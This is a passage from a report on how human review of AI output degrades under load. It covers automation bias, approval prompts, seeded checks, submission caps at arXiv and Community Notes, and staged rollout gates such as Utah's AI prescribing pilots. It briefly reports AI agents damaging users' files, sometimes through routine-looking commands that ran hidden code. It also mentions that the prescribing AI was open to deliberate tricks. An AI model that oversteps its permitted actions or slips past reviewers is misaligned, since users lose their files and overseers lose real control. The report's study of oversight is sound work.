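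On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also had the graders score answers that the models produced alone. Those scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. Yet people scored about 4.35 whether they used the best models or the weakest. They did better than the weak models did alone, but worse than the strongest models did alone.

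The participants did the task themselves with a chatbot's help rather than reviewing finished answers, and some may never have asked it for a complete answer, so the results don't establish that human review cancelled the gains from better models. They also had little reason to aim for the top score, since a 5 earned as much as a 7 and faster work paid more per minute. Merali didn't vary the workload, so the trial is no evidence about overload. It does show that a person with the final say can make the result worse, and an organisation should test whether its reviewers' edits improve the output.

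Reviewers often catch errors when the drafts are poor. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

### Following wrong suggestions

Automation bias can spoil a review even when reviewers have plenty of time. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,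 accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Each physician diagnosed six cases, and for one group the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of them. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, this group's average accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for physicians who got error-free suggestions. Only half of the group's cases had faulty advice, so accuracy on those cases presumably fell by about twice the difference between the averages.

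People may also be least able to correct a model on the questions where it most needs correcting. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that an AI model answered with low confidence, 76 of them incorrectly. Seeing the model's two best candidate answers helped people when the model was right but did not help significantly when it was wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

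None of these three experiments varied how much time people had. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did, with pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure did not change this rate, but it made the estimates in these cases less accurate. With only 38 cases, this is weak evidence that time pressure makes automation bias worse. The 7% cannot be compared with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right.

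It is unclear how strong automation bias is in everyday work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none. This fits Bartolucci and Vivo's model, in which people check less when they lose little from an error. However, the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed bad advice despite their expertise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

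The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It lists giving users accurate expectations of the system's performance as one possible remedy. The experiment with a language model as reviewer is consistent with this, since stating the true error rate was enough to make the model check.

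### Hundreds of approval prompts

AI agents that write code or manage files often ask the user's permission before they act, and a single session can produce hundreds of such requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge the action, for example because it showed a routine-looking command that ran a script containing other code. Some cases fell into both groups. Nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these numbers don't measure the risk of automatic approval. But they come from real use under a real load, unlike most experiments on automation bias.

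Users can switch off approval prompts and still oversee an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had replaced a gate with a switch. For actions that are easy to undo, relying on interruption could well be better than clicking "approve" hundreds of times. But it doesn't help when an agent deletes the only copy of a file before the user can react.

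### Missing rare errors

As AI models improve, errors become rarer, and people miss a larger share of rare things. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority view of seven students produced even more misses, because students were, on average, more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

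Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which were used to give participants feedback and rank them. Among the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer images were also cancerous, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the known-answer images were cancerous, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

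The participants in the field experiment could take as long as they liked over each image, so overload doesn't explain these misses, and any effect of overload would be additional. A better model may bring in more work while making errors rarer, so its reviewers would have less time per answer and would also expect to find no errors. The percentages probably don't carry over to reading an AI answer, which involves following an argument rather than glancing at a cell.

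### Seeded checks and review audits

The known-answer images on DiagnosUs are an example of *seeded checks*, items with a known answer that an organisation places in the queue to test whether reviewers are paying attention. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide for organisations that use AI agents, recommends mixing known-bad outputs into the ordinary approval stream. It also suggests having people evaluate real past cases with enough time, and comparing what they find with what reviewers catch at their usual load. The difference would directly measure how much more reviewers miss when they are overloaded.

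Stack Overflow has used seeded checks for years on posts written by people. Experienced users review suggested edits and posts that may be of low quality, and the site mixes in *review audits*, which are posts whose correct outcome is already known. Reviewers learn immediately whether they passed, and those who fail too many audits temporarily lose access to the review queues. The audits target users who approve everything without reading it, whom the community calls "robo-reviewers". The site also awards badges for completing many reviews, which gives people a reason to click through quickly.

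A robo-reviewer, who approves posts without reading them, passes every audit that contains a good post. If only one audit in ten contains a bad post, that reviewer will pass 90% of them. Audits therefore need a much larger share of bad items than the ordinary queue. Another reason to include more bad items is that people in the DiagnosUs experiment missed fewer real bad items when they saw bad items often and received feedback.

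Even with a good mix, passing audits doesn't prove someone reviews well. A reviewer may recognise an audit, for example by opening the post in another tab and seeing it has been deleted. Planted errors may be cruder than real ones, and *Counting the Bandages* warns that using them can overstate how much reviewers detect. An audit's expected answer can also be wrong, because highly voted posts aren't always good. No controlled experiment seems to have measured how much the audits improve reviewing on Stack Overflow.

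Seeded checks also take up capacity. If they made up 5% of the 450 items the team of five can handle a day, the team would spend 90 minutes a day on them, and each reviewer would see about 90 in 20 working days. If all of them contained errors and a reviewer caught 80%, the standard error of that catch rate would be about four percentage points. A manager could then tell that reviewer from one who catches 60%, but not reliably from one who catches 75%.

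### Time per decision and override rates

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. Organisations would track approvals per hour, the time spent on each decision and how often reviewers override the AI. If the load exceeded the limit, they would slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Their guide gives no measurements of how well this works.

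Time per decision should show when reviewers are overloaded even though the queue is short. In the table above, it falls from four minutes to one. Reviewers can inflate this time by leaving a page open while they do something else, so a long time is weak evidence of careful review. A very short time is more informative, because nobody can properly check a 500-word answer in ten seconds.

Override rates are harder to interpret. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that few edits may mean either that the model is accurate or that reviewers aren't looking closely. It cites a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the reviewers. An override target would therefore encourage some reviewers to change correct answers.

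The measures are more useful together. If overrides fall while reviewers take as long as before and still catch the seeded errors, the model has probably improved. If overrides fall while reviewers get faster and catch fewer seeded errors, they are probably approving outputs with little scrutiny.

### Shift limits and reserved decisions

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and people who no longer do the work themselves get worse at judging it. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills in the field. It is a position paper and does not test whether rotation or shorter shifts lead reviewers to catch more errors.

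Shorter shifts can make review worse if the volume stays the same. Suppose the five reviewers check answers for five hours a day instead of six. Their capacity falls from 450 answers to 375. If 450 still arrive, each answer gets 3.3 minutes rather than 4, and rested reviewers would have to find errors 20% faster to miss no more errors than before. A limit on shifts therefore has to come with more reviewers or fewer answers.

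Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, to keep them engaged and maintain their skills. The guide gives no measured effect for this either. The added work depends on how much time the AI saves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's simulation, a task takes an hour by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, so reserving a tenth of the tasks would add less than 2% to the load. If a task takes an hour by hand but only four minutes to check, reserving a tenth would make the load 2.4 times as large. An overloaded team could hardly manage that, but reserving one task in a hundred would add only 14%. If the AI does the task better than the people, as the best models did in Merali's trial, it may be wiser to let reviewers practise on cases the organisation has already settled.

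## Limiting what enters the queue

An institution that cannot add reviewers fast enough can try to reduce what reaches them. Naito's growth result favours this approach, since slowing the growth of the load delays overload for longer than a one-off increase in staff. The simplest tool is a *rate limit*, a cap on how many items a person, account or system may submit in a period. The main kinds of limit differ in what they count and who bears the cost:

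| Limit | What it counts | Who bears most of the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap per person | One person's submissions in a period | Anyone with more to submit than the cap allows | arXiv's two papers a month |
| Cap based on past quality | One person's submissions, with an allowance set by earlier ratings | Newcomers and people with poor records | Community Notes on X |
| Cap on total load | Reviewer time spent on all submissions | Whoever is still waiting when the time runs out | Naito's Flow-by-Flow |
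| Duty to check first | Nothing | Every submitter, for every item | LLVM's rules for AI-assisted code |

People can get around some of these limits by splitting their work across accounts or colleagues. A limit can also hold back honest people who produce a lot, favour those with more money or contacts, or push the same work onto another institution's reviewers.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two new submissions per calendar month from any one person, across all subjects. A person may also have no more than three active submissions at a time, a rule that dates from 2024 according to the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). Gault (2026) reports that before October, moderators used their discretion to restrict people who submitted an unusually large number of papers.

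Rejected papers count towards the limit of two, because moderators spend time on them. A paper that its author deletes before arXiv announces it does not count, and a paper that moderators hold for longer does not use up the next month's allowance. New versions of papers have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version. A paper counts only against the person who submits it, so a researcher can co-author any number of papers that other people submit.

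Boboris (2026) announced the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions grew about 10% a year from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then about 40% a year to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

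arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, so there were about 135 papers per moderator that month. The load was probably much less even than this, since submissions in arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time. Other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

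The cap has not yet reduced the total. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. One month is weak evidence of the cap's effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The total is also a poor measure of the moderators' workload. If the cap removed some of the worst papers and more people submitted one good paper each, moderators could have had less to do even in a record month. The number of support tickets and the time papers wait would measure workload better.

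Still, it isn't surprising that the total kept rising. Suppose that of 100 submitters, 80 send one paper a month, 12 send two and 8 send five. A monthly cap of two papers each would cut the total from 144 to 120, or by 17%. If submissions otherwise kept growing by 40% a year, the total would return to 144 in about six and a half months.

Naito treats limits per submitter as a way to slow growth, and calculates that a binding limit on the number of submissions stops volume from growing at all. A per-person cap does this only if the number of submitters stays the same and all of them are already at the limit. The cap stops one source of growth, the rise in papers per author that Boboris reports at repositories generally. Someone whose AI agents could write a paper every hour can still submit only two a month. But the cap does not stop more people from submitting, or people who used to submit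 one paper a year from submitting one a month.

### Objections to arXiv's cap

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap applies to everyone even though arXiv says a small share of authors causes most of the trouble. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters. Since a rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance, authors may also hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down. Avasthi would rather arXiv used AI to check submissions and processed papers faster if they link their claims to data and code.

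Targeting the worst authors is fairer in principle, but identifying them takes moderator time, which arXiv is short of, while enforcing a limit of two submissions takes none. Avasthi's proposal would avoid the problem if automated checks were good enough, and arXiv intends to improve its tools. The weaker part of arXiv's position is that the announcement gives no criteria for ending the stopgap.

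Co-authors can also stay under the cap by dividing submissions among themselves. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. Five colleagues can submit ten papers a month between them. This protects most honest research groups from the cap, but as Avasthi points out, a paper mill (a business that produces papers for sale) can rotate submitters in the same way. The cap is strictest for researchers who work alone, because they have no co-authors to share submissions with.

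Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author, Gault reports. Previously, an academic email address was enough. The change makes fake accounts less useful, but it also makes entry harder for newcomers who know nobody in the field.

Some of the papers that arXiv turns away will go elsewhere. They could go directly to journals and conferences, and Cutts notes that several of these have now adopted similar caps. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, says in its AI policy (excerpted in Price, 2026) that it is "happy to turn away work" that fits better elsewhere, and it names aiXiv, a server that takes papers written by language models. Sending papers to a server where readers expect AI-written work may do little harm, but sending them to a journal would move the load from moderators, who only screen papers, to referees,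 who are supposed to read them closely.

### Allowances that depend on past ratings

Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), lets contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. It limits how many notes each contributor can write, with higher limits for those whose earlier notes were rated more useful.

In September 2022, Community Notes began requiring new contributors to rate other people's notes and reach a Rating Impact score of at least 5 before they could write their own. According to a statement by the Community Notes team in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, this improved the average note so much that the team extended the rule to existing contributors, except those whose notes had already done well. The statement includes no figures. Another advantage of the rule is that every new writer does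 some reviewing before adding to the queue.

After that, the writer's allowance depends on Writing Impact, a score that rises when raters find the writer's notes helpful and falls when they find them unhelpful. In January 2024, a contributor's daily limit was their Writing Impact plus five notes, or one note if the score was negative. In Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), a contributor calculated that one account with a score of 252 could write 257 notes a day, and doubted that a single person ran the account.

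A limit based only on total score ignores how many notes a writer needed to reach that score. A writer who reaches 252 with 300 notes would get the same allowance as one who needed 5,000, although the second has given raters about 17 times as much to read. An undated guide by the media-monitoring company Meltwater describes a daily limit that also depends on the writer's hit rate, which is Writing Impact divided by the number of notes written. Under this rule, anyone with a negative score is still limited to one note a day.

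The 2024 formula would also have let an automated writer grow at a compound rate. Suppose a program uses its whole allowance every day and each note raises its Writing Impact by h on average. After t days its allowance is

5 × (1 + h)^t

With h at 0.05, the allowance doubles about every two weeks and passes 250 notes a day in under three months. Real growth would be slower because ratings take time to arrive. Even so, a limit based on quality does not necessarily protect reviewers' time, since a writer whose notes are rarely rated helpful could eventually submit hundreds a day.

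A fixed ceiling can limit how many submissions enter the queue. X's developer documentation for AI note writers sets a maximum of 250 requests a day for submitting notes, and 90 requests per 15 minutes for each of the programme's functions. These ceilings are high compared with what a person could write, so they mostly guard against runaway programs. Each AI writer can also submit only one note per post, but ten AI writers could still each submit a note on the same post.

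When X opened its AI Note Writer pilot in 2025, it announced that AI writers, like people, would have to earn the ability to write notes, and could gain or lose abilities depending on how helpful people found their notes. An operator needs a developer account and must enrol the program as an AI Note Writer. The program can then find eligible posts and have its drafts evaluated automatically before submitting them. Making AI writers earn their abilities is sensible, since an AI writer's error rate is probably more stable from week to week than a new volunteer's, at least until its operator changes the model.

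Past ratings are a poor guide if a bad writer can start again with a new account. Under the 2024 formula, a writer with a negative score could write one note a day, while a new writer with a score of zero could write five, so a writer with a negative score had a reason to open a new account unless admission took real effort. The programme uses an identity check for a related limit, on requests for notes. According to *Request a Community Note*, from X's documentation, people who aren't contributors need a verified phone number to request a note on a post. They start with five requests a day and get more if their requests lead to helpful notes, or fewer if contributors think the posts don't need notes.

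This kind of limit restricts newcomers more than arXiv's cap does, but is less restrictive for honest people who produce a lot. It can disadvantage people who write about obscure subjects, because their notes may attract too few ratings to build a record. Rating notes also takes reviewers' time. When raters are overloaded, a smaller share of notes gets enough ratings to count, so allowances are based on less evidence when they matter most.

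### A price for heavy submissions

Limits on the number of submissions count a two-page paper the same as a 200-page one. Naito's Flow-by-Flow, a theoretical design that no institution has tried, instead estimates how much work each submission creates for reviewers and limits the total. It does not judge the quality of the content, because an AI judge could be wrong and a human judge would use up the time the design is meant to protect.

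The estimate uses only features that a program can count. For a patent application, these are the number of claims (the separate statements of what the patent would protect), the length of the description and the number of cited references. For a paper, they include words, figures and supplementary files. Naito divides each count by the median in past submissions to get x, then multiplies the results together:

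S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w reflect how much each feature adds to review time. Suppose the median application has 10 claims, 30 pages and 20 references, and all the weights are 1. An application with 20 claims, 60 pages and 10 references scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The short list of references does not lower the score, because every factor is at least 1. Without that floor, an applicant could offset a large number of claims by citing very few references.

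Naito multiplies the features rather than adding them because an examiner may have to compare each claim with each reference. An institution could test this against its own records by fitting the logarithm of review time to the logarithms of the features, which would also give it the weights. If a sum fits better, Naito would use a sum. The medians should come from a fixed period, preferably before AI drafting became common. Otherwise, as applications got longer, long ones would no longer score as unusual.

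Some evidence suggests that such counts reflect how much work an application takes to review. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office in which those with more claims took longer to examine, whatever the outcome. But after the office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection. A score that combines several features is harder to lower this way, because an applicant who files fewer claims has to describe each one at greater length. However, a language model can rewrite an application to fit several constraints at once, and Naito accepts that the score will lose its effect as models improve.

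The second part of the design caps the total time that reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week for a team of examiners. Submissions that are within a person's allowance and have a score S below a threshold S₀ go straight into the queue. The others must first take a slower route at a cost to the submitter, and that cost rises in proportion to S/S₀ once the score exceeds the threshold. Reviewers take submissions in order, give each the time it needs, and leave any they don't finish for the next week.

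If K is the cap, A the review time that a period's new submissions need and Q the backlog, all in hours, the next period's backlog is

Q′ = max(0, Q + A − K)

The cap applies to the hours reviewers actually spend, so they never work more than K hours, even if the score is badly wrong. This removes the pressure to skim. But the backlog still grows without limit if A stays above K, so the institution must also raise the cost of the slow route or lower the allowances until A falls. If demand keeps compounding, the institution must reject or defer a growing share of submissions. An institution that can just handle all its submissions today would have time for only 19% of them after five years of 40% annual growth.

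This is better than letting reviews get shallower without anyone noticing, because people can see a backlog and argue about it. But it doesn't add any review capacity, and applicants may not care much whether their application is waiting or badly examined. For patents, Naito reduces the harm by using the filing date as the legal date, so inventors don't lose priority to a rival because of a delay, though the delay still hurts applicants who need a granted patent to raise money.

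### Four requirements for the slow route

Naito derives four requirements for the slow route, to keep it from becoming a new bottleneck or a loophole. It must not involve judging content, and it must not take up reviewer time in proportion to the number of submissions that use it. It must require a verified person to spend time, not money. That time must be spent separately on each submission, so that no certificate or flat fee clears a whole batch.

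The ban on monetary payment is the most questionable of the four requirements. Naito includes it because submitters' wealth differs by orders of magnitude, while everyone has the same number of hours in a day. A fee high enough to deter a large company would shut out an independent inventor. Charges per claim or per page meet the other three requirements but fail this one.

Naito's example of a route that meets all four requirements is identity-bound waiting, in which a verified person must wait for each extra submission. A company can hire people to wait, but each can give only their own hours, so the number of extra submissions depends on how many people it finds. That still favours companies with money, particularly where wages are low. Waiting is also harder for people with little free time, such as those caring for children, and identity checks reduce privacy. Naito concedes that the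 ethical drawbacks are serious and uses waiting to prove that the requirements can be met together, without presenting it as the best way to meet them.

Waiting also benefits nobody, whereas a fee could pay for more reviewers. Submitters who are competent to review could do that instead of waiting, which might be a better use of their time. Community Notes requires people to rate notes before they write them, and some conferences require authors to review. But somebody would have to check that submitters reviewed properly, which could break the requirement about reviewer time. Seeded checks might limit the time this takes.

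### The simulated gain of three years

In simulations of hiring and better tools alone, half the institutions were overloaded within about five years. Naito simulated Flow-by-Flow under the same assumed ranges and found that it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with those measures. However, most of the simulations showed no advantage if its effect on the load wore off within about six years.

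These three years follow from the assumptions and are not a forecast for any patent office or journal. Naito has no data on how quickly submitters would learn to evade the score, and identifies this as one of the two most uncertain parameters. The lasting part of the gain came from limits on the number of submissions rather than from the score, so if the score proved useless, an institution could drop it and keep the limits and the cap on review time, which would be far easier to introduce.

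Even simple limits may not survive a legal challenge. In 2007, the US Patent Office adopted a rule that allowed applicants up to 25 claims, including up to five independent claims, without meeting extra requirements. Opponents sued, and the office withdrew the rule in 2009.

The design also depends on reliable identity checks. Without them, a submitter could spread a large batch over many accounts and stay within the allowance on each, so Naito treats verification and limits on submissions as inseparable. Honest submitters who produce a lot fare better than under arXiv's cap, because they can make extra submissions by spending time. But long submissions require more of the submitter even when the length is justified, as it may be for a complicated drug application. A patent applicant can't easily go elsewhere, since only one office can grant a patent in each country, while an author facing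 a long wait at one journal can try another.

### Turning work away when reviewers run out

Journal editors sometimes limit their load more crudely, by returning a manuscript because they cannot find anyone to referee it. Like Naito's cap, this protects the depth of review, and it is more honest than accepting a careless report from whoever agrees to write one. But editors usually do this only after weeks of sending invitations, which wastes their time and the author's. A cap announced in advance would let the author submit elsewhere immediately.

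Refusing papers for lack of referees is also arbitrary, because a paper in a small or new field is more likely to run out of possible referees than one on a popular topic, whatever its quality. Authors gain nothing by splitting their work across accounts, and submitting often doesn't make any one paper more likely to be refused. The main problem is that the author will probably send the manuscript to another journal, whose editors may then invite the same few specialists, so the first journal reduces its own load without reducing the field's.

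The most extreme limit is to stop accepting submissions altogether. The Center for Open Science did this in August 2025 with its general server, OSF Preprints, and Cutts describes the pause as indefinite. Closing a queue keeps it from overflowing, but it shuts out good papers along with bad ones.

An organisation that runs the AI system itself can limit its queue much more easily, by generating only as many answers as its reviewers can check, without turning away honest submitters. Patent offices and preprint servers need rules about fairness and identity because other people decide how much to send them.

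### Making submitters check their own work

LLVM is an open-source project that produces compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run. Volunteers and company employees submit changes, and experienced maintainers review them. LLVM's policy allows contributors to use any AI tool, but they must read and review everything it produced before asking a maintainer to look at it. Contributors count as the authors, take full responsibility for the change, and must be able to answer questions about it. They should label contributions that contain a lot of AI-generated material.

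The policy's stated reason is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. It advises beginners to start with small changes they fully understand. Programs may not submit changes or comments without a person's approval.

If contributors comply, maintainers get better changes, which take less time to review, and fewer of them, because checking restores some of the effort that AI removed from writing. A contributor who needs half an hour to check each change can submit at most 16 in an eight-hour day, however fast the AI is. A verified person has to spend time on each submission separately, which is close to what Naito wants from the slow route, and unlike waiting, that time also produces something useful.

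Maintainers can't see whether a contributor has read the code. They can ask questions and check whether the answers make sense, but this takes time, and a contributor can have an AI write the answers. So the duty to read the code probably works best on people who mean to help and hadn't realised how much work they were causing. It also gives maintainers a stated reason to close a poor contribution without a long explanation, which may save more time than the duty itself does.

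arXiv has backed a similar duty with a penalty. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports, if there is "incontrovertible evidence" of it. References to papers that don't exist would qualify, and so would a leftover instruction from the chatbot to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the penalty but warned that it may be impossible to enforce on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

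Roughly, such a penalty will lead a purely self-interested author to check a paper if checking takes less time than the chance of being caught multiplied by the harm of a suspension, measured in hours of lost work. If checking takes two hours and a year's suspension is as bad as losing 100 hours of work, the chance of being caught has to exceed 2%. That seems achievable for invented references, which a program can look up, but much less likely for a subtle error in a proof or a statistical analysis. Careless authors will learn to have software check the references and nothing else. As models make fewer crude mistakes, papers will also contain less of the evidence that arXiv requires.

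The penalty deters only people with something to lose. An established physicist can't replace an arXiv account that holds 20 years of papers, but a paper mill can use another name. The punishment for not checking is therefore weaker for people who can open extra accounts, though they still have a duty to check.

Of these limits, the duty to check one's work does the least harm to honest people who produce a lot, since they can submit as much as they can check. It is harder on beginners, who may read an AI-written change carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. Contributors who don't want to check their work can also take it to a project without such a rule, and projects with one or two maintainers are the least able to deal with unchecked work.

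## Expanding use in stages as review permits

An organisation that runs its own AI system can start with a few users and add more in stages. It then needs a rule for when to start the next stage. A *capacity gate* admits more cases when reviewers have time to spare, which makes the growth *capacity-gated expansion*. An *evidence gate* relaxes review when past reviews have found few errors. (Baum and Laux use "gate" differently, for a person who approves each output.)

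A capacity gate depends only on whether reviewers can handle more work, and an evidence gate only on how good the AI is. People easily confuse them because both let a system grow in stages.

### Two rules with numbers

The hypothetical team of five can check 450 answers a day at four minutes each. Its capacity gate might have two parts:

- Add a new group of users only if utilisation is likely to stay at or below 0.80.
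- If utilisation exceeds 0.90 for five working days in a row, pause the newest group until there is room for it again under the 0.80 limit.

At 300 answers a day, utilisation is 0.67. The team can add a group that brings 50 more answers a day, because that raises utilisation to only 0.78. Another 50 would raise it to 0.89, so the next group has to wait until the team hires another reviewer. The gap between the 0.80 and 0.90 thresholds prevents the newest users from losing and regaining access every few days.

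The manager has to calculate utilisation from the four minutes each review requires, not from the time reviewers actually take. If reviewers spend only two minutes on each of 450 answers, utilisation based on their recorded time would be 0.50, and the gate would admit more users even though the team is already rushing its reviews.

An evidence gate for the same team could look like this:

- Stop requiring approval before release once the first 250 cases have produced no harmful error.
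- Require it again after one severe error, after two harmful errors in the latest 250 reviewed cases, or when the model or the type of case changes.

An AI that makes a harmful error in 1% of cases has an 8% chance of passing this test, while one with an error rate of 0.1% has a 78% chance. If the worse system passes and reviewers keep checking every case after release, there is a 71% chance that the two-error rule restores prior approval within the next 250 cases. The chance is under 3% for the better system. The test must not simply restart after each error, because even a poor system will eventually have 250 clean cases in a row.

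An evidence gate can also open for the wrong reason if reviewers are overloaded. In the earlier example, hurried reviewers corrected 3.0% of answers instead of 7.2%, although the AI was no more accurate. A rule that relaxed review once corrections fell below 4% would have taken effect because reviewers were missing errors. An organisation that uses an evidence gate therefore also needs to limit reviewers' load.

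### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah uses evidence gates for AI systems that prescribe medicines. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to prescribe, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession jointly grant the waivers, initially for 12 months.

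The company Doctronic has an AI that renews existing prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025. It has three phases:

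1. A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists several measures of progress, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next stage, but it gives no number either. So the decision rests largely on officials' judgement.

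The office has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The office also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (used for headaches) and flecainide (used for irregular heartbeat).

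Published results are limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk in cases where physicians and the AI had disagreed as minor to moderate at worst. A third-party test found possible weaknesses to deliberate attempts to trick the system, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The update doesn't state how many renewals the system had handled or how often physicians agreed with it.

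In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it leaves the objection to later phases unanswered, since patients would then get medicine before a physician had looked at the case.

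The system had not reached those phases by 4 November 2026. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request more than a year after the parties signed the agreement. A schedule based only on dates would probably have moved the pilot to a later phase by then.

Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne, which is a bigger step than renewing old ones. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

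The office describes stricter terms for pilots of this kind. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the system to block the request or pass it to a person. In the final stage, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month. The two accounts differ on the number of physicians and the timing of the samples, perhaps because the office described its general approach rather than Nolla's exact terms.

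### What a clean record can show

If physicians find no errors in n cases, the highest true error rate that remains plausible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 divided by n. With a higher error rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. For the Utah pilots this gives:

| End of stage | Cases reviewed so far | Highest plausible error rate, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate, one error found |
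|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval before issue | 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Doctronic, approval before issue | 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Nolla, review after issue | 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Doctronic, review after issue | 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% |

The table counts each patient as one case, uses Doctronic's original schedule, and assumes that physicians catch every error. If they catch 80% of errors, the limits are about a quarter higher.

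Even a long record without errors is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. An error that occurs once in 5,000 renewals has only a 22% chance of appearing in the first 1,250.

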